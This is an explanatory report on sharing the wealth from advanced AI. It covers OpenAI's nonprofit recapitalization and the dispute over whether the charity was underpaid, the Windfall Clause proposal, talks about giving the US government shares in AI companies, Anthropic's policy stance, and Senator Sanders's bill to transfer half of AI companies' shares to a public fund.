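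The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors get. When the deal closed, every other Foundation director also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to have one more of them serve only on the Foundation's board.

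The company must also give the Foundation reasonable free access to its research, models and staff, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Altman described a stronger promise in 2023, when he told Congress that OpenAI had explicitly reserved AGI technologies "for the Nonprofit to govern". The California agreement contains no such reservation, so the Foundation influences what happens to an AGI through its power over the company that owns it.

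Obsolete judged the terms a relative win on governance compared with the December 2024 plan, but an enormous loss on the profit caps. The charity did better than the figures circulating in 2024 suggested. Wiblin had mentioned $37.5 billion in equity, about 24% of the company at its valuation then, in exchange for giving up control. The charity kept control and received a slightly larger percentage, though most of the increase in dollars came from the sharp rise in the company's valuation.

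### Whether the charity was underpaid

#### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's main argument was that the charity's claim would be worth little if the company fell behind. In its response to the April petition, it told Bonta that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion, and that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion. Many investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who agreed had made their money conditional on a new structure.

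Its other argument was that the charity would get money sooner. Under the caps, the charity would receive its surplus only after investors and employees had been paid, and OpenAI expected to spend $115 billion more than it earned through 2029. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure gives the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A charity that wants AGI to go well has good reason to prefer $1 billion now to $10 billion after AGI arrives, when the important decisions may already have been made.

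But shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. Wiblin warned before the deal that a charity paid only in equity might be unable to spend it for ten years. That has proved too pessimistic, though the Foundation has so far given away only a small part of its wealth. It gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Taylor had announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI risks, but gave no timetable. At $1 billion every eight months, the Foundation would need almost 17 years to commit the $25 billion.

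#### The critics' case

The blogger thezvi estimated in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the charity lost more than $250 billion, and thought a loss above $500 billion was plausible. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI might have transferred more public wealth to private interests than any charity ever had. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's value to describe a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and nearly all of it goes to the nonprofit under the profit caps. thezvi called that calculation silly, and it is too speculative to establish what a fair price was in 2025.

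A calculation with less extreme numbers is more useful. If the caps totaled $272 billion, as Levine estimated, and the company was certain to pay out exactly its $500 billion valuation, the nonprofit would have received $228 billion under the caps. Instead it received shares worth $130 billion and a warrant that it valued at $26.8 billion two months later, or about $157 billion in total. On these assumptions, the charity was underpaid by about $71 billion.

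Uncertainty about the company's future widens the gap. Suppose OpenAI had an equal chance of paying out nothing or $1 trillion, which still averages $500 billion. The nonprofit would have received either nothing or $728 billion, an average of $364 billion. A claim on everything above a threshold is most valuable when the outcome could be extreme, as it could be for a company trying to build AGI.

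Other considerations make the gap smaller. thezvi thinks Levine's estimate was too low even when he made it, and OpenAI raised more money afterwards. If the caps totaled $343 billion, the exchange would have been fair assuming a certain payout. The $500 billion valuation may also have been high partly because investors expected the caps to disappear. If the caps totaled $272 billion, the nonprofit would have broken even had the company been worth about $429 billion with the caps in place.

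OpenAI's defense therefore depends on how much the caps held the company back. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a limit of 100 times the original investment does not really constrain fundraising. That seems right for a new investor in a company already worth hundreds of billions of dollars, since a 100-fold return would require it to become worth tens of trillions. It is less clear for later investors, who had lower caps. The earliest investors may already have been close to their limit. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculates that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, they would have reached it at a valuation of $300 billion. These investors had the most to gain from removing the caps, but OpenAI had already raised their money.

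thezvi therefore argued that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares and left the old caps in place. He doubted that people who had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion would demand refunds at $500 billion. This is the critics' best point, because the need for new capital does not explain a gift to people who had already invested. OpenAI might still have had to give something to Microsoft, which could block the deal. But that would explain a concession to Microsoft, not one to every capped investor.

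The critics are less convincing when they argue that the charity should have been paid for control. According to Obsolete, thezvi has argued that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company. OpenAI replied to the April petitioners that Musk's bid was irrelevant to the price because control was not changing hands. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the directors, so it should not also have received the full price for selling that power. It might still deserve something because the company's directors are now free to weigh stockholders' interests on matters other than safety and security. thezvi was reasonably happy with the control terms, and thought they would matter more than the money if they lasted.

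The warrant makes up for only part of the lost upside. The Information reported, citing a person involved in the restructuring talks, that at a valuation of $5 trillion the warrant could bring the Foundation shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars". Its 26% stake would be worth another $1.3 trillion if new share sales had not diluted it. At the same valuation, the old structure, with $272 billion in caps, would have given the nonprofit about $4.7 trillion.

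Several people checked the price before the deal closed. The nonprofit's board unanimously approved the terms after consulting independent financial advisers, although nearly all of the directors would also sit on the new company's board. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to advise Delaware. Bonta's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither Delaware's announcement nor California's agreement gives a figure for the profits above the caps.

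## Promising part of future profits: the Windfall Clause

OpenAI built its profit cap into its own structure, but researchers at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed that any AI company could make a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) outlined the idea in a short paper, *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a long report with the same title, which OpenAI helped to fund. The researchers were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause, but thought it deserved more work.

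Signing would be voluntary, but the contract would bind any company that signed. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) therefore places the clause midway between philanthropy and taxation.

### How much a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as a yearly profit, before income tax, of at least about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. They measure profit against world output because AI might make the economy grow very quickly, and a profit that would be exceptional today could be ordinary in an economy ten times larger.

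The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. World output should reach $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses International Monetary Fund projections. The table applies the schedule to a company that makes a $3 trillion profit in one year.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Rate | Owed on a $3 trillion profit |
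| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | First $123.6 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $123.6 billion to $1.236 trillion | 1% | $11.1 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.236 trillion to $12.36 trillion | 20% | $352.8 billion |
| Above 10% | Above $12.36 trillion | 50% | Nothing, because the profit is too small |
| Total | | | $363.9 billion, or 12.1% of the profit |

A company with a $500 billion profit would owe only $3.8 billion, while one with a $15 trillion profit would owe about $3.6 trillion, or 24%. The 20% rate starts at an annual profit not far below Anthropic's total value when it listed. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits exceeded 0.1% of world output. Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output in 2018.

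The 1% bracket would raise little money, but it would get the company and the recipient used to the arrangement while the stakes were low. A company that had paid for years would also find it harder to argue that it never meant the promise to bind it.

### Who would receive the money

The 2020 report sketches three possible recipients without choosing one. The first is a fund whose managers, experts from several countries, would make grants to whatever improves welfare most per dollar. State attorneys general often have little incentive to sue charities that misuse money, so the fund's charter could give outside parties the right to sue. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

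The choice matters because the $363.9 billion in the example, shared among everyone in the world, comes to only about $44 per person a year. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that some health programs, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than giving people cash.

The clause could send money anywhere, whereas a national tax would mainly benefit the country that collected it. The clause also requires only a company's agreement, not a political majority. Taxing the company would be simpler, however, and the report supports taxation too.

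### Why a company might sign before it knows whether it will win

Promising to give away part of an enormous profit costs a company little if it will probably never earn that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but they put the expected cost in 2019 at only $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1, which gives about $1.08 billion, still affordable for a large company.

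The company would benefit straight away, for example through public goodwill and an advantage in hiring researchers who care about the effects of their work. Governments might also be less likely to seize it. One precedent in the report is Union Minière, a Belgian mining company that made huge profits in the Congo from uranium for the first atomic bombs. Worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government money for social welfare in 1946. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

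Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that the clause could also give companies less reason to cut corners on safety to beat a rival, because they would gain something from the rival's victory. In their model, safety precautions slow a company down, the fastest company wins, and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone. When the companies know each other's abilities, the winner's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by how bad the companies consider a rival's victory, up to a maximum of 1.

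Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the companies consider a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster. The winner chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Now suppose every company has pledged half of the prize to causes they all like fairly well, and considers the donations only 20% as bad as a disaster. The 0.8 falls to about 0.44, and the chance of disaster falls to 55%. The winner and the losers are all better off on average, because no one benefits from the prize if there is a disaster.

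The illustrative schedule would usually take much less than half of the prize. A 12% pledge, as in the $3 trillion example, lowers the chance of disaster only to about 72%. A clause would have to cost the winner far more to make much difference to safety.

### Avoiding the payment

A company could try to book its profits in an affiliate that had not signed the clause. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Shareholders could not take the money out as dividends first, because the law requires a company to account for its debts before paying dividends.

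*The Windfall Clause* also considers a company selling its technology to a buyer that has not signed the clause. It argues that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing by accepting less than the technology was worth. That holds if everyone knows what the technology will earn, but not if its value is uncertain. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of earning $10 trillion next year and otherwise earns nothing, and a buyer offers $1 trillion now. A company that kept the technology would owe $1.76 trillion if it succeeded, an expected donation of $176 billion. If it sold, it would owe less than $9 billion, because the schedule takes a much smaller share of a $1 trillion profit than of a $10 trillion one.

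A company can also keep its profits low by spending its revenue on research and expansion. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova says the original clause is probably insufficient because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that donations based on the company's market value would be harder to avoid, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

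A company might break the contract, and *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that this would often be cheaper than keeping it. A law student wrote this analysis of English law and shelved the project in 2023. If a company broke its promise before the windfall arrived, a skeptical judge might dismiss the lost donations as speculation and award very little. If the company had already sold the technology to a buyer acting in good faith, the court would not undo the sale. The analysis recommends promising shares instead of cash, because English courts treat some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

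The company would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world by the time large payments fell due. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or threaten officials, or overwhelm the recipient in court. They suggest making the company pay the recipient's legal fees and giving the recipient access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. These measures would help only while courts could still enforce them. In a model by Bova and colleagues, companies rarely wanted to withdraw after learning who was ahead, but the model assumes that the winner pays, so it cannot show whether a real winner would.

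Saffron Huang and Sam Manning consider this timing the clause's main weakness. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* (2024), they argue that the clause takes effect only after wealth is extremely concentrated, when the company might be able to ignore it. They also doubt that governments would let a company grow that large. The US government broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue peaked at about 0.4% of world output. Huang and Manning understate the donations, though. They write that a company earning 10% of world output would give away about 1.81% of its profits, but under the schedule it would give 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of its profits.

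### Rivals that refuse to sign and recipients the donor controls

Investors might prefer a company that has not promised away part of its future profits, leaving more public-spirited companies short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest giving the recipient non-voting shares and letting the company sell new investors preferred shares, which would have first claim on the windfall. This would make fundraising easier at the recipient's expense.

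Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. No company would then be at a disadvantage, but a single refusal would prevent the clause from ever taking effect. Chinese developers would have to sign as well as American ones.

Another danger is that the company's managers would decide where the money went. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that a chief executive who personally controls a few percent of the profits could come to direct perhaps half of them, and that someone with strong political views would value that control almost as much as owning the money. A rival who hated those views would then have more reason to win. The model of Bova and colleagues supports part of this objection. If the losers dislike the winner's chosen causes as much as they dislike its victory, the donations don't make losing less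 bad for them, and the safety benefit disappears.

In the 2020 report's sketches, the recipient is separate from the company. The critic replied that managers would probably still have a lot of say in setting up the recipient, and proposed that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance. That seems the best remedy, although the companies would have to agree on whom to name.

The critic also noticed that the clause applies to profit before tax. On each dollar in the top bracket, a company would owe 50 cents to the recipient, so a 50% tax with no deduction for the donation would take the other 50 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could let an appropriate tax replace some or all of the donation.

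### Whether directors may make the promise

Directors of an ordinary company must act in its best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to donate hundreds of billions of dollars does not violate this duty to shareholders, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies have incorporated.

Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, including gifts that bring the company only goodwill. A gift must be reasonable, and the courts take some guidance from the tax rules, which let a company deduct donations of up to 10% of its taxable income. Under the illustrative schedule, donations would exceed 10% of profits once yearly profits passed about $2.4 trillion. But the report argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at about $100 million earlier that year,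 gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The options were reasonable pay at the time because they were likely to be worth far less.

Shareholders would probably have only three years from the signing to sue. Even if they won, a court would likely hesitate to cancel the rights of a recipient that had done nothing wrong, according to the report.

This is a good argument for a company with a remote chance of a windfall. No American court struck down a corporate gift in the modern cases the report reviewed, though none of those gifts was nearly as large. The argument weakens as the company gets closer to success, and the report says that signing would not breach directors' duties "unless windfall profits were imminent". If a company had a 10% chance of earning $3 trillion a year from 2036 onward, the expected cost of signing in 2026, discounted at 10%,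 would be about $154 billion. That is more than 140 times the cost in the 2019 example. Directors would struggle to justify that cost as a way to gain goodwill, especially if they had been telling investors that AGI was near.

Directors of public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, could also defend the promise as serving the company's public purpose, even if it cost shareholders more than it brought them.

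### Signatories and successors

No major AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reports no known example of a company creating a legally binding trust to carry out a promise of this kind. The closest current equivalent is Anthropic's pledge to its Public Benefit Fund, which was worth about $75 billion at the listing price and does not depend on a windfall. Unlike a Windfall Clause, the pledge keeps the money inside Anthropic and gives no outside recipient a contractual right to it.

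The idea of a trust for everyone has outlasted the clause. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, developed plans for a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share. Anna Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, proposes a global dividend that would go to the poorest communities first and expand as money came in. She considers paying for it with shares in AI companies, taxes, or a levy on companies that replace much of their workforce with AI. Each option has problems. Shares, for instance, are harder to evade than a profit pledge, but the fund would have to get them early and guess which companies will profit.

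Yelizarova also warns that people given a stake may not keep it. When Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed, many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, and ownership became highly concentrated. Czechoslovakia's vouchers worked better, which she attributes to public education and a more stable economy.

The Windfall Trust now does more to advise governments than to build a fund. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes it as a "policy accelerator", and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes the Trust's national working groups on AI and the economy among the projects it presents. According to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, the Trust and Partnership on AI brought 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies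 to Washington in July 2026 to work out which policies would make sense under two very different economic futures.

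## Giving shares to a public fund by agreement

A company can also give some of its shares to a public fund before anyone knows how much AGI will earn. The public would then already own part of the company, so nobody would have to collect money from an extremely powerful company years later, as they would under a Windfall Clause. OpenAI has discussed such a gift with the US government.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

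The idea appeared in public in April 2026, when OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every American citizen, including those who own no investments, a stake in the growth AI brings. OpenAI called its proposals "intentionally early and exploratory" and offered research grants to people who wanted to develop them.

OpenAI wanted the government and the companies to decide together who would pay for the fund, according to the passage quoted in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. The Decoder noted that the paper has no financing plan.

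OpenAI was clearer about what the fund would buy. It would hold long-term investments in both AI companies and the many other businesses that use AI. This mix would protect the public if competition kept AI developers' prices low, because most of the profit from AGI might then go to the businesses that use it.

The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens, regardless of their wealth. Futurism objected that this would make people's welfare depend on the booms and busts of the technology industry. A diversified fund would reduce that danger, but a fund that started with a gift of OpenAI shares would first have to sell some of them.

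### The talks with the Trump administration

Sam Altman had been promoting the idea privately for more than a year. NOTUS reports that he first suggested government shareholding to President Trump in early 2025 and discussed it with senior officials again in 2026. Companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the government might use the returns to pay every American household a dividend. Trump was already interested in a national investment fund, and in February 2025 he had given officials 90 days to plan one. Truman (2025) thought they were far from a convincing proposal.

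NOTUS revealed the talks in June 2026, two days after Senator Sanders announced his plan to take half of the leading companies' shares by law. Trump confirmed them the next day and said he wanted Americans to be partners "in this revolution", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Axios reported that supporters in the industry had been discussing stakes of 1% to 5%.

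Trump also said he had spoken to all of the companies, according to Fortune (2026), but a source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the administration. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported the same a month later.

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quoted a source who described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other AI developers to give similar stakes, and the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts the federal government has begun to open for children. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

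Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred shares to cash payouts, Tom's Hardware reported. Vance argued that taxes alone would not spread AI wealth widely enough and that workers also need a say in decisions, according to Digital Today. A 5% stake would give workers a say only if the shares carried votes and workers had some influence over how the fund used those votes.

By early December 2026, nobody had announced an agreement. Axios reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

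### Anthropic's position

Anthropic would rather put AI shares into individual accounts than into a state fund, at least at first. Its June economic policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment.

Anthropic proposes the accounts for the mildest scenario, in which unemployment is about 5%. It would expand the existing accounts for children to young adults starting work and people whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. People could use the money to retrain or move. Shares in AI companies could provide some of the funding, but *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that this would require a rule change, because the accounts can currently hold only index funds. Anthropic wants to start early so that the investments have time to grow. It concedes that the accounts would not help people much if they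 lost their jobs soon.

A later government would find it harder to divert money from individual accounts than from a state fund. But if people can withdraw their money, they may spend it all, much as many Russians sold their privatization vouchers cheaply in the 1990s.

Anthropic mentions AI sovereign wealth funds only for its worst scenario, in which unemployment rises above all historical peaks. It lists them as one of several options, including a universal basic income, and says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. It says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't give a percentage.

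Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more emphasis on taxes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces demand for workers. He mentions universal capital accounts as another option. He also worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI.

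In September, Amodei said that the government and the public need "to have a stake" in AI (quoted in Rupar, 2026). He seems to have meant a say over the technology rather than public shareholding, since he went on to say that this was why Anthropic had supported regulation. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, likewise reported that he preferred joint governance to control by the government alone.

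Anthropic's pledge to its Public Benefit Fund is also for 5% of its shares, but none of them go to the government or to citizens.

### What 5% would be worth

OpenAI was worth $852 billion after its latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $122 for each of 350 million US residents. If the fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would receive about $6. Senator Sanders's office used the same payout rate and roughly the same population to calculate that a $7 trillion fund could pay everyone $1,000 a year.

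The payments would be larger if other companies joined. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. The Fulcrum estimates that 5% stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would be worth about $800 billion. The table uses those totals and Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion at its listing.

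| Companies giving 5% | Value of the stakes | Per US resident | Yearly payment per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $122 | $6 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $118 billion | $336 | $17 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta | $385 billion | $1,100 | $55 |
| The Fulcrum's six companies | $800 billion | $2,286 | $114 |

The third row leaves out SpaceX, which owns xAI. Adding it at its November value of $1.95 trillion would raise the yearly payment from $55 to about $69. In the last two rows, much of the money would come from businesses such as online advertising and chips, and the owners of those businesses have not offered to share them.

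None of these payments would replace a lost wage, and they would matter to household incomes only if AI made these companies far more valuable than they are now. For a 5% stake in OpenAI to pay everyone $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth $140 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. If all four developers in the third row gave 5%, their combined value would have to rise about 18-fold to pay the same amount.

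Fortune (2026) asked how the government would earn an income from such investments. OpenAI expects to spend more than it earns through 2029, so it is unlikely to pay dividends soon, and the fund would have to sell shares to pay citizens. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 60% of its original shares left after ten years. It could also sell shares early and buy other investments, in line with OpenAI's April paper. That would make the fund safer, but the public would own less of OpenAI if the company built AGI.

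### Whose shares OpenAI would give away

OpenAI could create new shares for the government, or an existing shareholder could give up some of its own. In a September report on OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said which it intended. The donor might even be the OpenAI Foundation.

Suppose the Foundation owns 22% of the company, as estimated earlier. To give the government 5%, OpenAI would have to issue about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing shares, which would reduce every current holder's percentage by a twentieth. If the Foundation gave the government some of its own shares instead, only the Foundation's percentage would fall. The table assumes the company's total value stays at $852 billion.

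| Owner | Before the gift | OpenAI issues new shares | The Foundation gives its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 22% ($187 billion) | 20.9% ($178 billion) | 17% ($145 billion) |
| Microsoft, employees and other investors | 78% ($665 billion) | 74.1% ($631 billion) | 78% ($665 billion) |
| Public fund | None | 5% ($43 billion) | 5% ($43 billion) |

If the fund received new shares, the Foundation would lose about $9 billion and the other owners about $33 billion. If it received the Foundation's existing shares instead, the Foundation would lose nearly $43 billion, almost a quarter of its holding, and the other owners would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain objects that using the Foundation's shares would also give OpenAI an advantage over competitors whose investors had to accept dilution.

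The Foundation must already use its wealth for a charitable purpose, so a gift of its shares would add little to what the public already has. It would mostly change who benefits, from all of humanity to Americans. If the company gave new shares instead, most of the money would come from private investors, as people usually assume when they hear that an AI company will share its wealth with the public.

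The Foundation would keep control in both cases through its Class N stock, and the government would generally need the Foundation's approval to get new shares with voting rights in board elections.

### The case for a voluntary gift

The main advantage of a gift is that the owners consent. The government does not have to seize shares or pay compensation, and investors in other industries have less reason to fear that it will seize theirs. The cost to shareholders is also modest. OpenAI's investors accepted dilution of roughly 14% when the company raised $122 billion, although that sale brought in money and a gift would not.

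A gift might also be quicker than a compulsory transfer, since the companies would not fight it in court. But it could still take a long time if Congress had to approve it, and the companies would have to agree on terms with each other and the government.

Politicians on the left and right support some kind of sovereign wealth fund, among them Trump, Vance, Sanders and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, according to The Fulcrum. Polling cited by the Hoover Institution found that a majority of American workers support some form of public AI fund or dividend. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines do more of the work, income will go mostly to their owners, so more people need to be owners.

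This agreement doesn't extend to the amount. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, dismissed a small stake as "tip money" and told NOTUS that the government should take half of the companies, as Sanders proposes. A company that is free to refuse will offer only what it can easily spare, unless it expects a worse outcome from offering too little.

### Whether the gift buys protection

OpenAI needed the administration's goodwill when the 5% figure came out. The White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman wanted government contracts. According to Universal Asset Owners'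 *The State Buys In*, a government stake could support OpenAI's valuation before a listing by making the company harder to attack or tax punitively.

Even modest protection could make the gift worthwhile for shareholders. If they see a 10% chance that Congress will take half of their shares, their expected loss is 5% of their shares, so a 5% gift that removed the threat would cost them nothing on average. A gift of new shares would also pay for itself if it raised OpenAI's value by about $45 billion in another way, such as by speeding up approval of its models.

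In OpenAI's defense, Altman suggested the idea to Trump more than a year before Sanders announced his plan or the 5% figure became public, so he cannot have invented it in response to either. He might still have wanted the administration's favor in 2025. But OpenAI also wanted its competitors to give shares, which would be odd if its only aim were to become the government's favorite company.

Altman's motives matter less than what the government gives in return, because the shares are worth the same to the public whether he is generous or calculating. The government could accept them without promising anything about regulation, taxes or contracts, and could have people outside the White House manage them. It would still have an incentive to treat the company leniently, because the public would receive money when the company did well. If the payments were $6 a year, few voters would notice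 them fall, but the incentive would grow with the company.

Critics also worry about a bailout. Fortune (2026) warned that the talks might lead to a huge taxpayer investment in unprofitable companies. A gift of shares would cost taxpayers nothing, and if OpenAI failed, the public would lose only those shares. But a government that had told all households that they owned part of OpenAI might find it hard to let the company fail, and might spend far more than $42.6 billion to save it.

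## Taking half of the shares by law: the Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants Congress to require public ownership instead of waiting for companies to offer it. On June 18, 2026, he introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make AI companies hand half of their shares to a public fund. The bill's text describes the transfer as an excise tax, a tax on a particular activity. Sanders justifies the transfer by describing AI as a public resource built from humanity's knowledge. He told the Senate that he wanted to tax the companies' stock because it was "far more valuable" than their profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

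### The law article behind the bill

The idea came from *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), in which law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued shares. Sanders cited the article in a New York Times op-ed as a basis for his bill, according to TaxProf Blog's *Bearer-Friend and Polcz on Taxing Ai* (2026).

One of their reasons for a tax in shares is that an income tax collects nothing from a company that is still losing money. Another is that a tax in shares reaches owners whom the United States cannot tax directly. If Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns a tenth of an AI company, issuing new shares shrinks the fund's portion along with everyone else's. The company needs no cash to pay the tax, and it already has experience issuing stock. Shares also bring votes and inside information, so the public's representatives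 could act before a product did harm, whereas regulators often react afterwards. In *Tax Without Cash*, Bearer-Friend (2021) had already argued that paying taxes in things other than money is still common, though he also saw substantial dangers in it.

The professors admit that their tax would slow AI development, because investors would put in less money and public directors might delay some projects. But they think the harms of AI are worse than a slowdown.

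Sanders went further than they did. His bill takes half of the company and keeps taxing new shares afterwards, whereas they did "not envision a controlling interest" and wanted a rate that would discourage private investment as little as possible.

### Which companies would owe the tax

A corporation or partnership would owe the tax once its AI business took in more than $200 million in a year, starting with 2026. Affiliated companies count as one, so a developer could not escape by splitting itself into small pieces. AI business means any activity related to:

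- data centers that develop or run AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have very dense or liquid-cooled equipment
- chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the Treasury would adjust every year
- advanced robotics

Sanders says the tax is for the largest AI companies, but $200 million is a low threshold in an industry where one developer is worth $1.5 trillion. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would have to pay. (The headline is wrong about the payment, which would be $1,000 a year.) The test counts only a company's receipts from AI business, not its receipts from all sources, as Reason reports.

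Including chips and data centers makes sense because a tax on model developers alone would miss their suppliers' profits. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also wanted to reach suppliers, but suggested covering only those that earn more than a certain portion of their revenue from AI companies. The bill has no such limit. A construction company with $200 million of data center work might owe half of its shares, even if most of its work was building hospitals.

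The threshold also creates a cliff. A robotics company worth $2 billion would owe nothing if it had $199 million in sales, but at $201 million its owners would lose shares worth $1 billion. A company near the threshold would have a strong reason to turn customers away. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention graduated rates, which would soften this effect, but Sanders chose a single rate.

The bill may not cover a company that keeps its AI to itself. A hedge fund that built AGI and used it only to trade could argue that its receipts came from trading rather than from AI. The words "related to" might defeat that argument, but a court would have to decide.

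### How 100 shares become 200

The bill accepts only newly issued shares as payment of the tax. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the government, which would then own 100 of 200. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

The table applies this to OpenAI's ownership at the close of its 2025 recapitalization.

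| Owner | Before the tax | After the tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 13% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 13.5% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 23.5% |
| Public fund | None | 50% |

The Foundation's stake has probably fallen to about 22% since then, so the bill would leave it with about 11%. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the Foundation would lose about $94 billion, compared with $9 billion if OpenAI issued new shares to give the government 5%.

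#### Special shares

The bill would give the government half of every class of stock, including the special shares that control OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI would have to issue the government as many Class N shares as the Foundation holds. The Foundation normally has the right to refuse this, but the bill overrides any such right. The Foundation could no longer choose OpenAI's directors on its own, and the bill has no rule for settling disagreements between the Foundation and the government.

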